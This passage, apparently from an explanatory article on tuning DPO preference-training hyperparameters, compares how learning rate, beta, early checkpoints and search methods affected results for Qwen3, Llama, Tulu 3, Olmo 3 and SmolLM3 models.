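But UltraFeedback is also smaller. A run on it lasted about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on the main data, so the policy could change less at the same learning rate. For the two largest models, the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was four times as high, which nearly offsets the 4.3-fold drop in steps. Some of the apparent effect of the data may therefore come from the length of training. Training length doesn't explain why the best β also rose from 0.01 to 0.04. In addition, the best learning rate was again the highest one tried.

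Rules of thumb can also miss the best setting. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends searching learning rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the one used for supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen3 models were fine-tuned at 30 millionths, so the rule gives a range of 1.5 to 6 millionths. That range includes the best overall setting for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did best slightly above the range, and the 14-billion-parameter model did best at 0.4 millionths, almost four times smaller than the range's lower end.

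### Early checkpoints

A short trial on the target model was a better guide than settings copied from another model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tested checkpoints throughout each run and compared the early rankings with the final ones. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the correlations between the overall scores at that point and the final scores were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the run that led at 600 steps also finished best.

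On UltraFeedback, the correlations for chat scores after 30% of training were between 0.65 and 0.85. They didn't always rise steadily. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.08 after 20% of training and 0.72 after 30%. For the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the settings that led after 20% of training were also the best at the end. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the settings that finished best didn't lead until step 1,400.

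These results support using early scores to drop the weakest candidates, but not to pick a winner. A developer who trains nine candidates for 30% of a run and continues only the best three uses the compute of 9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.8 full runs instead of nine.

Evaluation reduces the compute saved by stopping weak runs early, especially for small models. Testing the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 runs took 410 GPU-hours, more than the 234 spent training them, though the testing covered many checkpoints and used two judges. For the 14-billion-parameter model, testing took 614 GPU-hours and training took 2,809, so stopping early saves much more.

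The early rankings also came from checkpoints within full-length runs. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell steadily to zero, so at the 30% mark it was still about 78% of its peak. A separate run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a learning rate of zero and might have ranked differently. The correlations may also overstate how well an early result predicts a new run at the same settings, because the early and final checkpoints shared a random seed.

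### Does the search method matter?

Software can use the results so far to choose which settings to try next. The researchers simulated five search methods, with the chat score as the target, using models fitted to their existing results instead of training new policies. Only CQR, which predicts both a new setting's score and the uncertainty of that prediction, reliably beat the baseline, random search, in all four versions of the simulation.

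With time for eight full runs on each of two machines, CQR's choice scored only 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations higher than random search's, which was already about one standard deviation above the average setting. With time for only one run on each machine, no method was detectably better than random search, because the methods had too few results to learn from. Developers with small budgets will probably gain more from a good measure than from a more sophisticated search algorithm.

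### How open projects choose their settings

Open post-training projects mostly choose settings by downstream tests, and they did so before there was systematic evidence against validation loss. *Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, reports average benchmark scores for models trained on UltraFeedback with 11 combinations of method and settings. The supervised model scored 55.7 before preference tuning. Only two combinations beat it, both using DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token, and the better one scored 57.3. Training for three epochs instead of one, with the same method, learning rate and β, lowered that score to 53.4, which was worse than no preference tuning.

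A test on the 70-billion-parameter model gives independent evidence that the best learning rate depends on the data:

| Preference data | Learning rate of 0.5 millionths | Learning rate of 0.2 millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 72.74 | 71.17 |
| Final mix | 71.14 | 74.35 |

Choosing the learning rate on the earlier mix would have lowered the score on the final mix by about 3 points. Judging the final mix at that rate could also have led the researchers to conclude that it was the worse data set. Each figure appears to come from a single run, but a reversal this large is hard to dismiss as noise.

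*Olmo 3* (2025) treats the amount of preference data as another setting to tune. Its developers trained for one epoch, varied the learning rate and dataset size, and chose candidates by their scores on a suite of benchmarks. They found that stopping early was important. They also read each candidate's answers to a set of informal questions, which they call vibe-tests, because a benchmark average can miss faults that are obvious to a reader.

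Their results show the same conflict between tests. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered its IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised the IFEval score to 89.0. When another training stage follows DPO, developers may therefore do better to judge DPO settings by the final model, though each trial then takes much more computation.

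A single test can also mislead, partly because scores are noisy. When the Olmo 3 developers repeated their evaluations of 14 models, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, but only 0.2 on MMLU. In Hugging Face's tests of SmolLM3 without extended reasoning, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did best, but mostly because of one coding benchmark, so the team used 1 × 10⁻⁶ instead.

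The SmolLM3 team also found that β = 0.1 worked best and that smaller values left the model worse than before tuning, but in the Qwen3 grids the best overall β was 0.01 at every size. These results don't contradict each other, because SmolLM3 used different data and APO-zero instead of DPO. The playbook's explanation is less convincing because it describes a small β as keeping the model close to the reference model, which is the reverse of β's role in the DPO derivation.

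Other projects have reused settings from earlier work. *OLMo* (2024) took its DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, its β of 0.1 and its three epochs from *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tulu 2 paper. Reusing settings can be risky because they may not suit a new model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) ran its own search and found that the OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher learning rates than those in the Llama-based recipe from Tulu 3.

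Reused settings can also distort research on data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference data sets, using the Tulu 3 value of β for seven of its eight models and the Tulu 3 learning rate for five. If each data set has its own best settings, such a comparison partly measures how well each one suits the shared settings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a fairer procedure that gives every data set the same number of trials, covering four learning rates and two values of β.

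Following Tulu 3, the same researchers trained their best set-up with five random seeds and kept the best result. This is a sensible way to get a good model to release, but the highest score overstates how well the settings usually work, so the average is worth reporting too.

Choosing settings on the same questions used for the final results creates a similar bias. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reduced this problem by choosing settings on GSM8K's training questions and ARC-Challenge's validation questions. IFEval has no separate set of questions for this purpose, so the paper used IFBench, a different test of instruction following.
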